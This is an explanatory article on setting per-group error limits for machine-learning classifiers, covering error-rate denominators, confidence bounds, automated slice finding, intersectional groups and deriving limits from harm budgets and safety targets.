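# Error limits for named groups as deployment requirements, and how to check models against them over time

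## What a group limit is and why an overall error rate is not enough

An organisation that uses a machine-learning model to sort cases into two kinds, such as fraudulent and honest payments, usually sets a target for the model's overall error rate, such as at most 2% of decisions wrong. A group limit is a maximum for one kind of error in one group of cases, and the organisation deploys the model, or keeps it running, only if the model meets that limit. Group limits exist because a model can meet the overall target and still fail badly for some of the people or situations it deals with.

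Product owners set group limits for their own models, and buyers include them in specifications for suppliers. Regulators can impose them on a whole class of products. In railways and other safety-critical industries, safety engineers set them by starting from the harm a failure would cause and working back to an acceptable failure rate. All of them follow much the same steps. They choose the groups, decide which error to limit, set the maximum rate, and write the requirement so that an outsider could test it. Someone then tests the model before release, keeps collecting evidence while it is in use, and acts if it no longer meets a limit.

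### Groups and error rates

A group is a set of cases defined by a rule on recorded features, such as "applicants under 25" or "images taken at night". The cases need not be people, and one case can belong to several groups. Software teams also call a group a slice or a subpopulation. For example, *Overton* (Ré, Niu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which Apple's engineers name and track slices.

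The error rate of a group is the share of its cases that the model gets wrong. For a model that gives a yes-or-no answer there are two ways of being wrong, and they usually hurt different people. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the model wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that it misses. (Medical papers tend to report the complements: sensitivity is 100% minus the false negative rate, and specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate.)

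For example, a bank might use a model to check payments for fraud. The group of interest is payments from accounts less than 30 days old, which make up 2% of all payments. Here are hypothetical counts for 100,000 payments.

| | New accounts | All other accounts | All payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudulent payments | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Frauds the model missed | 76 | 210 | 286 |
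| Honest payments | 1,800 | 97,000 | 98,800 |
| Honest payments the model flagged | 324 | 1,358 | 1,682 |
| All errors | 400 | 1,568 | 1,968 |
| **Error rate** | 20% | 1.6% | 1.97% |
| **False positive rate** | 18% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| **False negative rate** | 38% | 21% | 23.8% |

Each rate has its own denominator. For new accounts, the error rate is the 400 errors divided by all 2,000 payments. The false positive rate is the 324 false alarms divided by the 1,800 honest payments, because only an honest payment can result in a false alarm. The false negative rate is the 76 missed frauds divided by the 200 frauds.

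The choice of denominator changes the result a lot, and it is easy to get wrong. Dividing the 324 false alarms by all 2,000 payments gives 16%. Dividing them by the 448 payments that the model flagged (the 324 plus the 124 frauds it caught) gives 72%, which is how often a flag is wrong. People could take either of these figures, or the false positive rate itself, as "the share of false positives", so a limit of "2% false positives" means very little without a stated denominator.

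When positives are rare, a model can also have a low overall error rate without detecting any of them. A model that never flagged anything would make 1,200 errors in this table, one for each fraud, and its error rate of 1.2% would be lower than the real model's. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, make the same point about an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8% at detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

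Most of these models produce a score, and the decision threshold is the score above which the output counts as positive. Raising it gives fewer false alarms and more misses. The decision threshold is a setting of the model, whereas a group limit is a requirement on the results, but many authors call both a threshold. Changing the setting can greatly affect a group's error rate. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the face-search software behind the British police's national database and found that one threshold gave a false positive rate of 2.7% overall and 9.9% for Black women, while a stricter one gave no false positives.

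### How the average passes while the group fails

Suppose the bank had asked only for an overall error rate of at most 2%. The model in the table would pass, with 1.97%. Yet it gets one in five payments from new accounts wrong, which is ten times that limit.

The overall error rate is an average weighted by each group's share of the traffic. New accounts make up 2% of the traffic and have a 20% error rate, so they add 0.4 percentage points to the total. All other accounts make up 98% and have a 1.6% error rate, which adds about 1.57 points. Because new accounts have so little weight, their error rate can change a lot without moving the total much. If the error rate for the other accounts fell to 1%, the model could get 51% of the payments from new accounts wrong and the bank's overall rate would still be 2%.

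An overall error rate also gives a team little incentive to improve results for new accounts. Cutting their error rate to 1.6%, the same as everyone else's, would lower the overall rate by less than 0.4 points. Cutting everyone else's rate from 1.6% to about 1.2% would lower it by the same amount, and may well be easier.

The overall error rate also depends on the mix of cases, even when the model doesn't change. If a marketing campaign raised new accounts from 2% to 5% of payments, the overall error rate would rise to 2.5% and the bank would miss its target. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs would correctly report 94% accuracy, while a colleague with the opposite mix would correctly report 86%.

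The failing group can also be large. Wiesbrock gives a hypothetical example of a driverless train that may fail to detect a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. The system misses light-skinned people once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which roughly meets the limit, but half the people face twice the permitted risk. Wiesbrock concludes that testers have to prove that the system meets the limit for each skin-colour group separately. The same reasoning applies to any average.

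A model's overall accuracy can hide differences in the errors it makes for each group. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to spot an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. It was right on 87% of them but missed 53% of the enlarged hearts. Accuracy was lower for Black patients than for White patients (83% against 87%), yet the model missed a smaller share of the enlarged hearts among Black patients (40% against 57%). It also raised false alarms on 11% of Black patients without the condition, compared with 6% of White patients without it. Which group came off worse depends on which error does more harm, and a single accuracy figure cannot settle that.

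Bissoto and colleagues then had an algorithm sort the images into 15 clusters. In the worst cluster, the model flagged nearly every image, with a false negative rate of 2%, a false positive rate of 98%, and an accuracy of 61%. The algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the clusters, so a cluster full of "yes" answers is partly a product of that method. Still, these were X-rays of actual patients, and nobody could have inferred such a cluster from the 87%.

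### Metric, requirement and decision rule

Discussions of model quality tend to confuse metrics, requirements and decision rules. A metric is what somebody measures, such as the false positive rate for payments from new accounts. A requirement is a condition that must be met, such as keeping that rate at or below 2%. A decision rule specifies what happens if the requirement is not met. For example, the bank might withhold the model, or send flagged payments from new accounts to a member of staff before blocking them.

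Many organisations have only the metric. They track error rates by group on a dashboard, but nobody has said what rate is too high, so people argue over each bad figure. A requirement without a decision rule is a little better, but people still have to argue about what to do once the model fails, when those who want to ship it have the most to lose.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical decision-support systems before deployment, has all three parts. One of its metrics is the difference in AUC between groups, where AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. By default, this difference must be at most 0.05. The decision rule depends on the criterion. A poor result on the Equity criterion leads to a demand on the supplier during procurement but does not block deployment.

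Setting the requirement also involves awkward choices that an "accuracy of 98%" leaves open. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether performance should meet the threshold for every relevant subgroup, and how much of the uncertainty range around a measurement has to fall on the right side of that threshold.

### Absolute caps and gap caps

A group limit can be an absolute cap or a gap cap. An absolute cap limits one group's error rate, as in "the model flags at most 2% of honest payments from new accounts". A gap cap limits the difference or ratio between two groups' error rates, as in "the false positive rate for new accounts is at most one percentage point above the rate for other accounts".

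The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2024) sets standards that sign-in devices with a fingerprint or face reader must meet for certification. It includes an absolute cap on errors, but the cap applies to all users together, not to particular groups. The false reject rate, the share of the rightful user's attempts that the device refuses, must be below 7% at the basic levels and below 5% at the higher ones. The document specifies the denominator and counts an attempt as a rejection if the device fails to capture a usable image.

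*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives an example of a gap measured between a group and the whole population. It audited COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend, on the records of 6,781 people. The audit formed 58 groups from race, gender and age, and aimed to flag every group whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the population average.

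The gap between two groups' error rates can look small as a difference but large as a ratio. Error rates of 0.1% and 0.4% are only 0.3 percentage points apart, but one is four times the other. The ISO/IEC (2024) standard on demographic differences in biometric systems provides for both calculations, so whoever sets a limit on the gap has to specify which one applies.

An absolute cap of 2% still allows one group to have an error rate of 1.9% and another 0.1%, while a gap cap allows two groups to be equally badly off. If the bank's model started flagging 18% of honest payments from old accounts too, the gap would vanish without helping anyone. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes a deeper problem with gaps. Groups often differ in their data, so the best result any model could reach differs between them too. Night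 images, for example, may contain less information than day images. A model that does as well as possible for every group can therefore break a gap cap, and the only way to satisfy the cap may be to make the model worse for some group. Gaps still deserve attention because they are often the first sign of a fixable fault, but this problem makes an absolute cap the safer starting point where errors do serious harm.

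### Measured rates and true rates

Error rates are never known exactly, though we have treated them as known so far. A group's true error rate is the rate over all the cases from that group that the model will process, and a tester sees only a sample of them. A different sample would give a somewhat different rate by chance.

In a small sample, the measured error rate depends heavily on luck. Suppose the limit is 2%, the model's true error rate in the group is 4%, and the tester checks 100 cases. The tester will find four errors on average, but has about a 23% chance of finding two or fewer. If the tester simply compares the measured rate with the limit, the model will then pass even though its true error rate is twice the limit.

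An upper confidence bound guards against this. It is a figure above the measured rate, computed by a method whose result rarely falls below the true rate, for example in only 5% of samples. If the bound is under the limit, there is good evidence that the true rate is too. The bound gets closer to the measured rate as the sample grows. For a measured rate of 2%, the upper bound at the 5% level is about 6.2% with 2 errors in 100 cases, 2.9% with 20 in 1,000, and about 2.2% with 200 in 10,000.

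None of these three results would establish that the true rate is at most 2%. Establishing that a model meets a limit requires a measured rate below the limit, and well below it if the sample is small. The FIDO Alliance applies its 7% and 5% caps to the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, which leaves roughly a 10% chance that the true rate is above that end. Its requirements note that vendors will aim for much stricter figures than the official ones to avoid failing by chance, because results vary between tests.

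Whether a sample is too small depends on the denominator of the error rate being measured. If the bank tests its fraud model on 1,000 random payments, about 20 will come from new accounts and about two of those will be fraudulent, so the group's false negative rate will be based on about two cases. The X-ray study had the same problem with far more data. For its 1,164 images of Black patients, Bissoto and colleagues could estimate accuracy to within two percentage points either way, but sensitivity only to within six, because sensitivity is calculated only from patients who had an enlarged heart.

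A confidence bound accounts only for chance in which payments were sampled. If the test payments come from a quiet month, or if staff have labelled some frauds as honest, the measured error rate and its bound will both be wrong, but the bound will look just as precise.

A test can therefore also be inconclusive. Cherian and Candès separate certifying a group, or showing that the model performs adequately on it, from flagging a group, or showing that the model does not. They require stronger evidence for certifying because they consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag. If a model makes two errors in 100 cases from a group with a 2% limit, the group can be neither certified nor flagged, since the true error rate could easily be 1% or 5%. This result will be common for small groups, and the decision rule has to specify in advance whether such a model may be released.

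## Choosing the groups

Group limits protect only the groups that somebody has named. The bank in the previous section could see that its model got 20% of payments from new accounts wrong because someone had thought to count those payments separately. Candidate groups can come from the law, an analysis of who would be harmed, the conditions the model will work under, the needs of the business, past failures and automated searches. A list drawn from only one of these sources will probably miss groups that another would catch.

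### Where the names come from

For a model that makes decisions about people, the list of groups usually starts with the characteristics that discrimination law protects, such as race, sex, religion and disability. Legislators chose these to prevent unfair treatment, so they don't cover groups such as night images or new accounts. In *SliceTeller*, Zhang, Piazentin Ono and colleagues (2022) treat both kinds of group as issues to resolve before a product is released. For example, a credit-scoring model must not discriminate against minority groups, and a self-driving car's vision model should detect objects in different weather and at different distances.

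An analysis of harm starts from a wrong decision and identifies who would suffer most from it. If the bank's model blocks an honest payment, most customers are annoyed and use another card. A customer with no other card may miss a rent payment, so that group belongs on the list even if the model does no worse on it than average. An analysis of harm can also reveal groups that are missing from the data. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian detector whose training and test images may include no wheelchair users. No analysis of those images would reveal the problem, so somebody has to think of wheelchair users and collect pictures of them.

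Operating conditions are the natural source of groups for machines that work in the physical world. Safety engineers describe the conditions a system must cope with, such as lighting and weather, in an operational design domain. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* that groups drawn from this description are the most useful because developers can act on them. If a pedestrian detector misses people who are partly hidden, the team knows which images to gather. For an app, the equivalent conditions would be device, language, region and software version.

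Some groups matter for commercial reasons. An early published example comes from Overton, Apple's system for naming and tracking subsets of data. Ré and colleagues describe a product feature that accounts for only 0.1% of queries but appears in an advertisement, so a failure there would be unusually visible. They say production applications commonly have hundreds of subsets like this.

In Overton, an engineer tags individual examples with labels such as "nutrition-related queries", and the system reports accuracy and other measures for each tag. The engineer can also declare a tag to be a slice, which gives the model a little extra capacity for those examples. With the same training data, one production system improved by over 50 points of F1 (a score from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) on a rare slice of queries with ambiguous names.

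Past incidents reveal groups that nobody foresaw. Yang and colleagues describe a tester of fraud-detection models who reuses the test groups from earlier models, then looks for new groups in production data and old mistakes. It takes skill to turn one mistake into a rule that defines a group. If a bank blocks a customer's payment to a hospital abroad, the group to add is probably "payments to foreign healthcare providers". A few more complaints may show whether "foreign" or "healthcare" is the part that matters.

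Even a careful team will overlook some groups. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), Chung, Kraska and colleagues trained a model on census records to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. Its average loss, a measure that grows as predictions get worse, was 0.35 overall, 0.22 for women and 0.41 for men. It was 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates, a group few people would have thought was at risk. Chung and colleagues built Slice Finder, a program that looks for such groups automatically.

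### How a slice-finding algorithm works

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, published a faster successor to Slice Finder. It needs a table with one row per case, a column for each feature and a column marking the model's errors. It gives every possible group a score that rewards a high error rate and penalises small size:

*score = w × (group's error rate ÷ overall error rate − 1) − (1 − w) × (all cases ÷ cases in group − 1)*

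The user chooses the weight *w*, between 0 and 1. A group with a score above zero is worth reporting, and the whole dataset always scores zero.

1. The user turns every feature into categories. Sagadeeva and Boehm cut numerical features such as age into ten ranges of equal width.
2. For each single value, such as "new account", the algorithm counts the cases and the errors. It discards values with no errors or too few cases. The default minimum is 32 cases or 1% of the data, whichever is larger.
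3. It scores the remaining groups and keeps the best few.
4. It joins the groups that are still large enough into pairs, such as "new account and foreign currency", then joins pairs into triples, and so on.
5. Before counting the cases in a combination, it works out the best score that combination could possibly have. A combination can't contain more cases or more errors than either of the groups it came from. If even the best possible score is too low, the algorithm drops the combination and everything that would be built on it.
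6. It stops when no candidates remain or when it reaches the maximum number of features set by the user.

Step 5 makes the search fast without changing the result, because a dropped combination could never have made the final list.

The weight *w* can determine whether the search finds a group. New accounts make 2% of the bank's payments and have an error rate 10.2 times its overall rate. With *w* at 0.95, the value in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments, new accounts score about 6.3 and would be a strong candidate. With *w* at 0.5, they score about −20 and the search excludes them. The minimum size can also exclude groups. In a dataset of 192 million rows from the advertising company Criteo, only 209 of 75.6 million feature values were common enough to pass step 2. A search like this is good at finding large groups with moderately raised error rates, but it can easily miss a small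 group with a very high error rate.

Slice Finder can miss groups for different reasons. Once it finds a group that fails, it doesn't search the smaller groups inside it, and Sagadeeva and Boehm object that this may hide the worst ones. It also combines a feature's rare values into a single "other values" group.

Both programs need recorded features, which most images lack. Gannamaneni and colleagues have an image-labelling model tag each picture along dimensions chosen by safety experts, then run SliceLine on the tags. They tested this on a model that had to recognise people in photos, using 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces. The model was right on 94% of them, but it often mistook people in hats for objects. For women wearing hats, the true error rate was 69%. With the automatic tags it appeared to be only 38%, because the labelling model had put thousands of other photos into the group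 and diluted the errors. A correction based on a hand check of 60 images per attribute raised the estimate to 61%. The correction can also overshoot. For people with hats and no beard, it gave 69% when the true rate was 51%.

Other programs group images or texts by overall similarity and then try to describe each cluster. This can reveal weaknesses that no expert thought to list, but the description is often wrong. As *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) explains, a model that fails on such a cluster often performs well on the whole group that the description names. For example, a program might label a cluster of dark, blurred bicycle photos "bicycles", though the model performs well on photos of bicycles in daylight. A limit needs a rule that an outsider can apply to new cases, so a cluster can't be used for a limit until someone has written and tested such a rule.

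### Why a group found by search needs fresh data

A search picks out the groups that look worst, and some of them look bad only by chance. Suppose a program compares 200 separate groups of 100 cases each, and the model's true error rate is 4% in all of them. There is about a 75% chance that at least one group will show ten or more errors. A team that saw only that group would think it had found a serious fault, but a fresh sample of 100 cases would contain about four errors. Chung and colleagues make the same point about significance tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one, and a search may run thousands of tests.

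Sagadeeva and Boehm thought their method was unlikely to produce false discoveries, because it requires large groups and a person inspects the short final list. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) gives reason for more caution. The study took answers by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to 115 questions about long documents and split the questions into two parts. In the first part, 20 of 34 yes-or-no properties of the questions were associated with a difference in error rate of at least ten percentage points. Only three of the 20 showed a difference that large, in the same direction, in the second part. Only one of the 20 had a difference clearly larger than shuffled data would produce, and it shrank from 36 points in the first part to 5 in the second. On the same questions, SliceLine reported groups with error rates of 85% to 93%.

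Dataset size explains much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers. In a census dataset of 2.5 million people, SliceLine's 1% minimum means at least 24,000 cases per group, so chance has little effect on a group's measured error rate. Many teams have only a few hundred labelled cases, which is much closer to the situation that Repantis and colleagues studied.

The remedy is to divide the data before the search begins. The program searches one part, and the team writes down the exact rule for each group it finds before anyone looks at the other part. New cases from production are even better as the second part. If the team adjusts a rule after seeing the second part, it needs a third part to test the adjusted rule.

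The model may still have a real problem with a group that fails this check. With samples as small as those in the language-model study, Repantis and colleagues' procedure would confirm a true difference of 15 points less than 4% of the time. The difference would have to be about 46 points for the procedure to confirm it 80% of the time. It therefore makes sense to keep collecting cases from an unconfirmed group. For images, *GH-ESD* (2025) suggests also checking whether errors become more common as cases fit the group's description more strongly. If a model makes more errors on "partly hidden pedestrians", for example, it should do worse on people who are 80% hidden than on those who are 20% hidden.

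### Combinations of features

Most of the groups so far are defined by a single feature. Combinations of features matter too, but their number grows very quickly. Five features with four values each give 20 groups defined by one feature, 160 defined by two, and 1,024 defined by all five.

Most of the full combinations will be nearly empty. Suppose the bank tests 10,000 payments, the four values of each feature have shares of 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%, and the features are unrelated. Then the expected number of payments is 100 or more in only 21 of the 1,024 combinations, and less than one in 667 of them. The bank couldn't enforce a limit on every combination. But a team still can't ignore combinations, because a model can pass every check on single features and fail badly on a combination of two.

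Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one side, though the problem can happen by accident. The table shows a hypothetical fraud check on loan applications with a 5% limit on false positives. Each of the four inner cells contains the same number of honest applicants.

| False positive rate | Men | Women | All |
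|---|---|---|---|
| **Black applicants** | 8% | 1% | 4.5% |
| **White applicants** | 1% | 8% | 4.5% |
| **All** | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Men, women, Black applicants and White applicants each have an error rate of 4.5%, so the model passes every check on a single feature. But it fails for Black men and White women, whose error rates are 8%. Kearns and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a model accepts all Black men and White women and nobody else, and so accepts exactly half of each race and half of each gender. They found similar but milder patterns when they trained ordinary models on real data.

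The table is easy to fill in for two features. For dozens, Kearns and colleagues turn the audit into a prediction problem. The auditor takes only the truly negative cases, here the honest applicants, and trains a second model to predict from their protected characteristics alone whether the first model flagged them. The second model will find no useful rule if the flags are unrelated to those characteristics. Any rule it does learn, such as "flagged if a Black man or a White woman", describes a group with an unusually high false positive rate. When flags are rare, the auditor has to give more weight to a missed flag than to a wrong guess of "flagged", because otherwise the best prediction would always be "not flagged".

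Checking every possible group can take too much computing time. Thirty yes-or-no characteristics give over a billion full combinations, and Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no method can always find the violations in a manageable time as the number of characteristics grows. The proof concerns the worst possible datasets. In practice, they used simple regression methods to audit groups defined by 18 protected characteristics in a dataset on crime in American communities. When a shortcut like this finds a group, anyone can check that group's error rate directly, but there may still be a violation when it finds nothing.

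Their criterion also differs from a group limit because it gives less weight to small groups. It multiplies the gap between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate by the share of all cases that are in the group and truly negative. For the bank's new accounts, the gap is 16.3 percentage points and the share is 1.8%, which gives about 0.003. A group ten times as large with a gap of only 1.6 points would also get about 0.003. Kearns and colleagues discount small groups because nobody can measure their error rates well, which is reasonable for a search. But a 2% limit on new accounts applies however few of them there are, so the audit is best used to find candidates for the list.

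They also warn about groups defined after seeing the results, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group "people this model got wrong". A complaint about a group should be considered only if the rule for membership makes sense without knowing the model's mistakes.

### Where the boundary runs

Two people can agree on the name of a group and still disagree about what belongs in it. Yang and colleagues ran into this when they tried to pick out product reviews that contained a negation. Searching for "not" and "n't" selected 52% of the reviews, while a second list with words such as "no", "never" and "nothing" selected 19%. A supplier and a buyer who had agreed on an error limit for "reviews with negation" could both test in good faith but use quite different texts.

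Broad categories are a problem because they average over people with different experiences, just as an overall error rate does. The category "Asian Pacific Islander," for example, originated in the late 1960s as part of an effort to unite disparate groups, according to *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022). The study compared models trained with this category kept whole and with it split into finer groups, and the finest labels did not always give the smallest gaps between groups. In one dataset on travel times, an algorithm did best when it treated Asian Pacific Islanders as two groups. But the study always measured the gaps across the finest groups in the data, which numbered more than ten. It seems right to do the same for error limits, letting developers train with whatever categories work but testing on the narrowest ones the data will support.

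There is often too little data to measure error rates for very narrow groups. The same study kept only racial groups with at least 300 people and at least 30 of each outcome. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025), which estimated how sick patients had to be before doctors admitted them to hospital or intensive care, left out "Native American" because the sample was small and "Other" because the label was too vague. People recorded as "mixed" can disappear from an analysis in the same way. Researchers can defend these exclusions in a paper, but if a deployment requirement leaves out the same people, a model can fail them without breaking any limit.

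A partial remedy is to add a residual group, "everyone in no other listed racial group", with its own error limit. This group can hide differences too, because its members may have little in common, but it ensures that every case is covered by a limit. The team should also name the groups it could not test (a later section covers how many cases a test needs).

How membership is recorded can also change who is in a group. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) lists three ways of recording a patient's race: the patient picks a category, the patient answers questions about ancestry, or a researcher classifies the patient from observed characteristics. These methods can put the same person in different groups. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) adds that practice varies over time and between research studies, official statistics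 and clinics. If patients reported their own race in the test data but a receptionist records it in production, the limit will apply to a somewhat different group from the one in the test.

Which record to use depends on how the errors arise. A face-recognition system works from what the camera captures, so visible features such as skin tone are more relevant than the group a person chose on a form. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) cites audits of face-analysis software that used visible features for this reason, and warns that results by group depend heavily on the categories and measurements chosen. For a model that works from patient records, self-described race may be the better choice, especially if the hospital will have patients' own answers in production. When group membership is missing, some teams guess it from other data. A later section covers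 the errors this introduces.

A team can also cheat, or fool itself, by the way it draws group boundaries. Suppose the limit on false positives is 5% and the model flags 70 of 1,000 honest applicants under 25, which is 7%. It flags 45 of 1,500 aged 25 to 29, which is 3%. If the team redefines young applicants as those under 30, the rate becomes 115 out of 2,500, or 4.6%, and the model passes without any change to its decisions. Splitting the group can also hide a failure, because each piece may be too small for a clear result. Someone has to choose the age bands, and users of *Divisi* (2025), a tool for exploring subgroups, raised the question of which variables to include and how to divide them into ranges. The danger comes from making these choices after seeing the results.

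### Fixing the list

The team should therefore settle the list before anyone has test results for the model it wants to release. One workable procedure is this.

1. The organisation names one owner for the list. At Apple, individual engineers could be responsible for particular subsets, which works well for improving the model. The owner of a list of limits should be someone whose own deadline doesn't depend on the model passing.
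2. The owner collects candidates from all the sources above. This means talking to lawyers, customer support and the engineers who know the operating conditions. The owner also records the candidates that were turned down, and why.
3. For each group, the owner writes a rule on recorded fields, with exact boundaries, the origin of each field and the treatment of missing values. Two people then apply the rule separately to the same 100 cases. If they disagree, the wording needs more work.
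4. The team counts the cases in each group, with separate counts of truly positive and truly negative cases. Groups with enough data get a limit. The others stay on the list as "watched", which means that the team reports their errors and tries to collect more cases.
5. The team adds combinations that someone has a reason to worry about, and runs a search over the rest. It confirms anything the search finds on fresh data.
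6. The owner dates the list and gives it a version number. The acceptance test, the check made before release, uses that version.

For the bank's fraud model, part of the list might look like this.

| Group | Rule | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts | Account opened less than 30 days before the payment | Analysis of harm | Limit |
| Older customers | Aged 70 or over on the day of payment | Law | Limit |
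| Phone payments | Payment channel recorded as "phone" | Operating conditions | Limit |
| Instant transfers | Product code of the newly advertised service | Commercial importance | Limit |
| Foreign healthcare | Recipient is a healthcare provider outside the country | Past incident | Watched |
| New accounts, foreign currency | Both conditions hold | Search, not yet confirmed | Watched |

The list will need to grow. An incident that fits no listed group should trigger a review, as should a new market or product feature, a change in the law, or a search result confirmed on fresh data. The owner then has a fixed period, such as 30 days, to decide whether to add a group. A new group would normally start as watched and get its limit at the next release, but the limit should apply at once where errors do serious harm. Yang and colleagues describe a data scientist who regularly reviews new data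 for gaps in the test list, and a quarterly review would catch changes that no single incident reveals.

The owner can add a group at any time, because adding one while leaving the others unchanged can never make a failing model pass. However, more groups mean more false alarms unless the test corrects for their number. Removing a group or moving its boundary can make a failing model pass, so the owner should make such changes only between releases, give the reason in writing, and report the next release's results under both the old rule and the new one.

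## Choosing which error to limit and how much of it to allow

Once an organisation has fixed its list of groups, it has to decide which error to limit in each group and how much of it to allow. Both decisions depend on what a wrong answer does to the people it affects.

### Who bears each error

When the bank's model flags an honest payment, the mistake harms the customer, whose card may be refused at a supermarket till. When it misses a fraud, the bank or the person whose money was taken bears the loss. A limit on the false positive rate protects honest customers, and a limit on the false negative rate protects victims of fraud.

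The same technology can need a limit on false positives in one use and on false negatives in another. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, give the example of face recognition. If police use it to find wanted people in a crowd, a false positive can lead to an unjustified arrest. If an immigration authority uses it to check that people are keeping to their visa conditions, the dangerous error is a false negative, because failing to recognise someone may look like a violation and could lead to deportation.

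It also matters whether anyone can correct the error in time. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency braking system for cars that a Swedish research project built in a simulator. If the system overlooks a pedestrian, the result may well be fatal, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes when no pedestrian is there, the harm is probably less severe, but the driver cannot counteract it. The team allowed the system to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but to raise false alarms in only 0.1% of images.

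Accuracy seldom belongs in a requirement because it counts both kinds of error as equally bad. Mittelstadt and colleagues give offering someone left-handed or right-handed scissors as their example of a suitable use for it. The word is also ambiguous. One SMIRK requirement specifies "an accuracy of 93%" in identifying pedestrians. The testers got 96.1% by dividing the correct detections by all the images within range, including several thousand with no pedestrian. Dividing by only the images with a pedestrian gives 99.9%.

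A limit on only one type of error is easy to meet, since a model that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero. The more harmful error should get the stricter limit, but the other needs a limit too. A later section describes how police lost useful matches when they raised a decision threshold to reduce false positives.

### Starting from a harm budget

A harm budget limits how much harm one person may suffer in a given period. Suppose a customer makes 200 legitimate purchases a year, and the bank decides to allow at most one wrongful refusal a year on average. The false positive rate may then be at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Anyone can discuss "one refusal a year" without knowing statistics, and the method also gives the right denominator for the rate, which is the number of legitimate purchases.

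This limit controls only the average number of refusals per customer, not how they are spread among customers. If refusals fell at random, about 37% of customers would have none in a year, 37% would have one and 26% would have two or more. Real refusals are likely to be more concentrated, because a model that flags someone for their usual habits will tend to flag them again. If the bank decided instead that at most 5% of customers should have any refusals in a year, the limit would be about 0.026%, twenty times stricter.

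The limit can also differ between groups. Customers who make 400 purchases a year need a limit of 0.25% to get the same protection. For customers with no other card, the bank might allow one refusal every five years, which at 200 purchases a year means a limit of 0.1%.

Weighing one kind of harm against another is harder. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) cites estimates for tools that predict reoffending, which put the harm of a false negative at between 2.6 and more than 15 times that of a false positive. Someone who accepts the lower figure should label a defendant high-risk when the probability of reoffending is above 28%. At a ratio of 15, the cut-off falls to about 6%. These cut-offs would produce very different systems, so the organisation should record the ratio it used and who chose it.

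### Taking the existing process as a baseline

A model usually replaces an existing process, such as a team of reviewers or an older set of rules. The organisation can measure that process's error rate for each group and require the model to do no worse. This requirement is easy to defend because no listed group is worse off under the model. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, mentions a related idea from machine vision, where a study based its requirements on image changes that don't affect human vision. If a person can still see the object, the system should be able to detect it too.

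But few organisations know their own staff's error rates by group. To find out, they need a sample of cases that both the staff and the model decide, and somebody has to establish the right answers. Misses are especially hard to count. If the bank's staff review only suspicious payments, nobody knows how many frauds were among the rest.

The old process may also have treated the group badly, and the baseline would then make that treatment the standard. Two processes with the same error rate can also distribute their errors differently. If one reviewer wrongly refuses a customer, another may accept them, while a model will keep making the same mistake. The baseline is therefore most useful as an upper limit on the number the other methods produce.

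### Working down from a safety target

Safety engineers start with how often a dangerous event may happen and divide that allowance among the parts of the system. A model's permitted error rate therefore depends on the system around it. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Implementing requirements using ML*, note that the same model can be fit for purpose in one system but not in another.

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, gives a complete example. A camera on a taxiing aircraft films the ground ahead, and a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs so the system can warn the crew before they enter a restricted area. The limit on the network's misses comes from these steps.

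1. Safety assessors rate a missing warning as a "minor" failure, because the pilots are looking out for signs themselves. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure at most once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree, which is a diagram of how failures of components combine, gives the sign detector a share of that allowance. It may fail in at most 4 of 10,000 flights.
3. An average flight passes two such signs, so Pai halves the figure. The detector may overlook a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 approaches.
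4. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available for a warning. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so it overlooks the sign only if the network misses it in seven or more.
5. Let *m* be the chance that the network misses the sign in one image. If the images are independent, the chance of exactly *k* misses is C(12, *k*) × *m*^*k* × (1 − *m*)^(12 − *k*), where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* images out of 12. Adding this up for *k* from 7 to 12 gives the chance of overlooking the sign. It reaches 2 in 10,000 when *m* is 12.4%.
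6. Pai leaves a margin and sets the limit at 10%.

A network that misses one image in ten is therefore good enough for a system that is allowed to miss only one sign in 5,000.

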